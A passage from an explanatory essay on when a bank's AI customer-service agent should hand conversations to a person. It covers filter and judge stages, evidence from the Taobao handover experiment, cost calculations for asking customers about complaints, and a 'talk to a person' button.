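The filter cuts the judge's readings by 89,600, or about 90%, but its mistakes add £15,500 in costs. It therefore saves money only if each reading would cost more than about 17p. The bank could also loosen the filter until it misses almost nothing, but the judge would then have to read more.

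Shared misses raise recall when the filter runs first and lower it when either one can trigger escalation. If the filter catches everything the judge would have caught, the system still catches 80% with the filter first, but escalating when either fires catches only 90%, not 98%.

*Evidence-in-the-Loop* measures each stage of a customer-service system separately. The first stage selects 50 candidate answers from a help library, and later stages choose among them. In a test of 309 queries, the 50 candidates included the right answer about 97% of the time, so later stages could not have found it for the other 3%. The next stage ranked the right answer first for only 56% of queries, which showed the developers where to look for improvements. A bank that uses a filter also needs to measure each stage separately, and its elusion test must include conversations that the filter rejected. Fin's hybrid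 doesn't have this problem, because its router and its language model handle different conversations.

### A late alarm recovers less

A trigger that checks the conversation after every message can wait for more evidence, but the customer may get angrier in the meantime. The best evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' experiment on Taobao. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of 647 customer-service workers to supervise an AI agent, while the other 345 handled all their chats themselves. Fewer than 6% of the 680,676 chats in the data were simple enough for the agent.

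The researchers matched each of the 11,069 chats that the agent had started with a similar chat handled entirely by a person. They matched on the topic, the mood and urgency of the customer's opening message, and the worker's record, among other things. These are the differences from the matched chats:

| How the agent's chat went | Chats | Rating, on a five-point scale | Customers back within a week with the same issue |
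|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor detected a request beyond the agent's ability | 4,879 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 1,362 | −0.52 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) |
| Monitor detected frustration | 954 | −0.93 | +6.0 points |
| Nobody took over | 3,874 | −0.86 | No clear change |

When the agent had only reached its limits, a handover brought service back to the level of an ordinary human chat, although it took longer. A handover after frustration had built up did not bring service back to that level. Workers who took over frustrated customers' chats also put in less effort. They sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with about 10 in the other handovers, and showed initiative in 44% of chats, compared with 57%. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers hold back when they think a chat can't be saved.

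The experiment doesn't prove that earlier handovers would have fixed this, because Alibaba randomised which workers had the agent, not when workers took over. Customers became upset in the frustrated chats, while many of the matched chats presumably stayed calm, so the frustrated chats would probably have had lower ratings however well the workers responded. Still, a bank has good reason to report how early its trigger fires as well as its recall, for example as the share of complaints caught before the customer has to repeat a request.

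Checking more often also produces more false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless messages will flag about 1% of harmless five-message conversations, if each check is independent.

### Asking the customer

Between staying silent and handing over, the agent can ask, "Do you want me to handle this as a complaint?" Suppose each question costs £1 in delay and annoyance, 70% of customers with a complaint say yes, and everyone else says no. The expected costs are then:

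- Stay silent: £500 × p
- Ask: £1 + 0.3 × £500 × p
- Hand over: £5 × (1 − p)

Asking is cheapest when p is between about 0.3% and 2.6%. Below that range the agent should answer, and above it the agent should hand over without asking. The question suits a message like the polite one about the second £35, where the customer knows the answer but the agent can't tell from the text.

The question can't help customers whose complaints the trigger scores near zero, because the agent never asks them. Some customers who are asked will say no because "complaint" sounds hostile or because they expect to fill in a form. The bank can't rely on a "no" either, because the message may still meet the regulator's definition of a complaint. Asking "Would you like somebody to look into the second £35?" would probably get more honest answers. The agent should ask only once, because repeated questions give customers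 another reason to complain.

The bank could ask everyone at the end of the chat, which would not depend on the trigger. But many customers would ignore the question. On Taobao, only 17% of chats received a rating.

### A permanent route to a person

A button marked "Talk to a person" works whatever the customer has typed, so it can help when no trigger would catch the request. California's new law will require large businesses to offer a route of this kind. Typed requests still need a trigger, though. Yarullin reports that most of Fin's escalations now come from what customers write, not from its button.

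The escalation route also has to lead to a person. Mazza and Levi's program counts a reply as a handover if it transfers the user, opens a ticket for a specialist or promises that a person will be in touch, but not if it only gives a phone number, which leaves the customer to start again.

*Agentic Metacognition* (2025) argues that the system should start the handover, so that a frustrated user doesn't have to keep asking. A button relies on the customer to start it, so it misses people who don't expect a person to help, have no time to queue, or don't realise that the agent's answer was wrong. It also misses fraudsters, who won't press it.

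Suppose that 80 of the bank's 200 missed complaints fall in the range where the agent asks, and 56 of those customers say yes. If a quarter of the remaining 144 press the button, that adds 36. The bank now reaches 392 of the 500 customers, or 78%, without the trigger recognising complaints any better. The other 108 include many of the politest customers, who say that everything is fine and close the chat.
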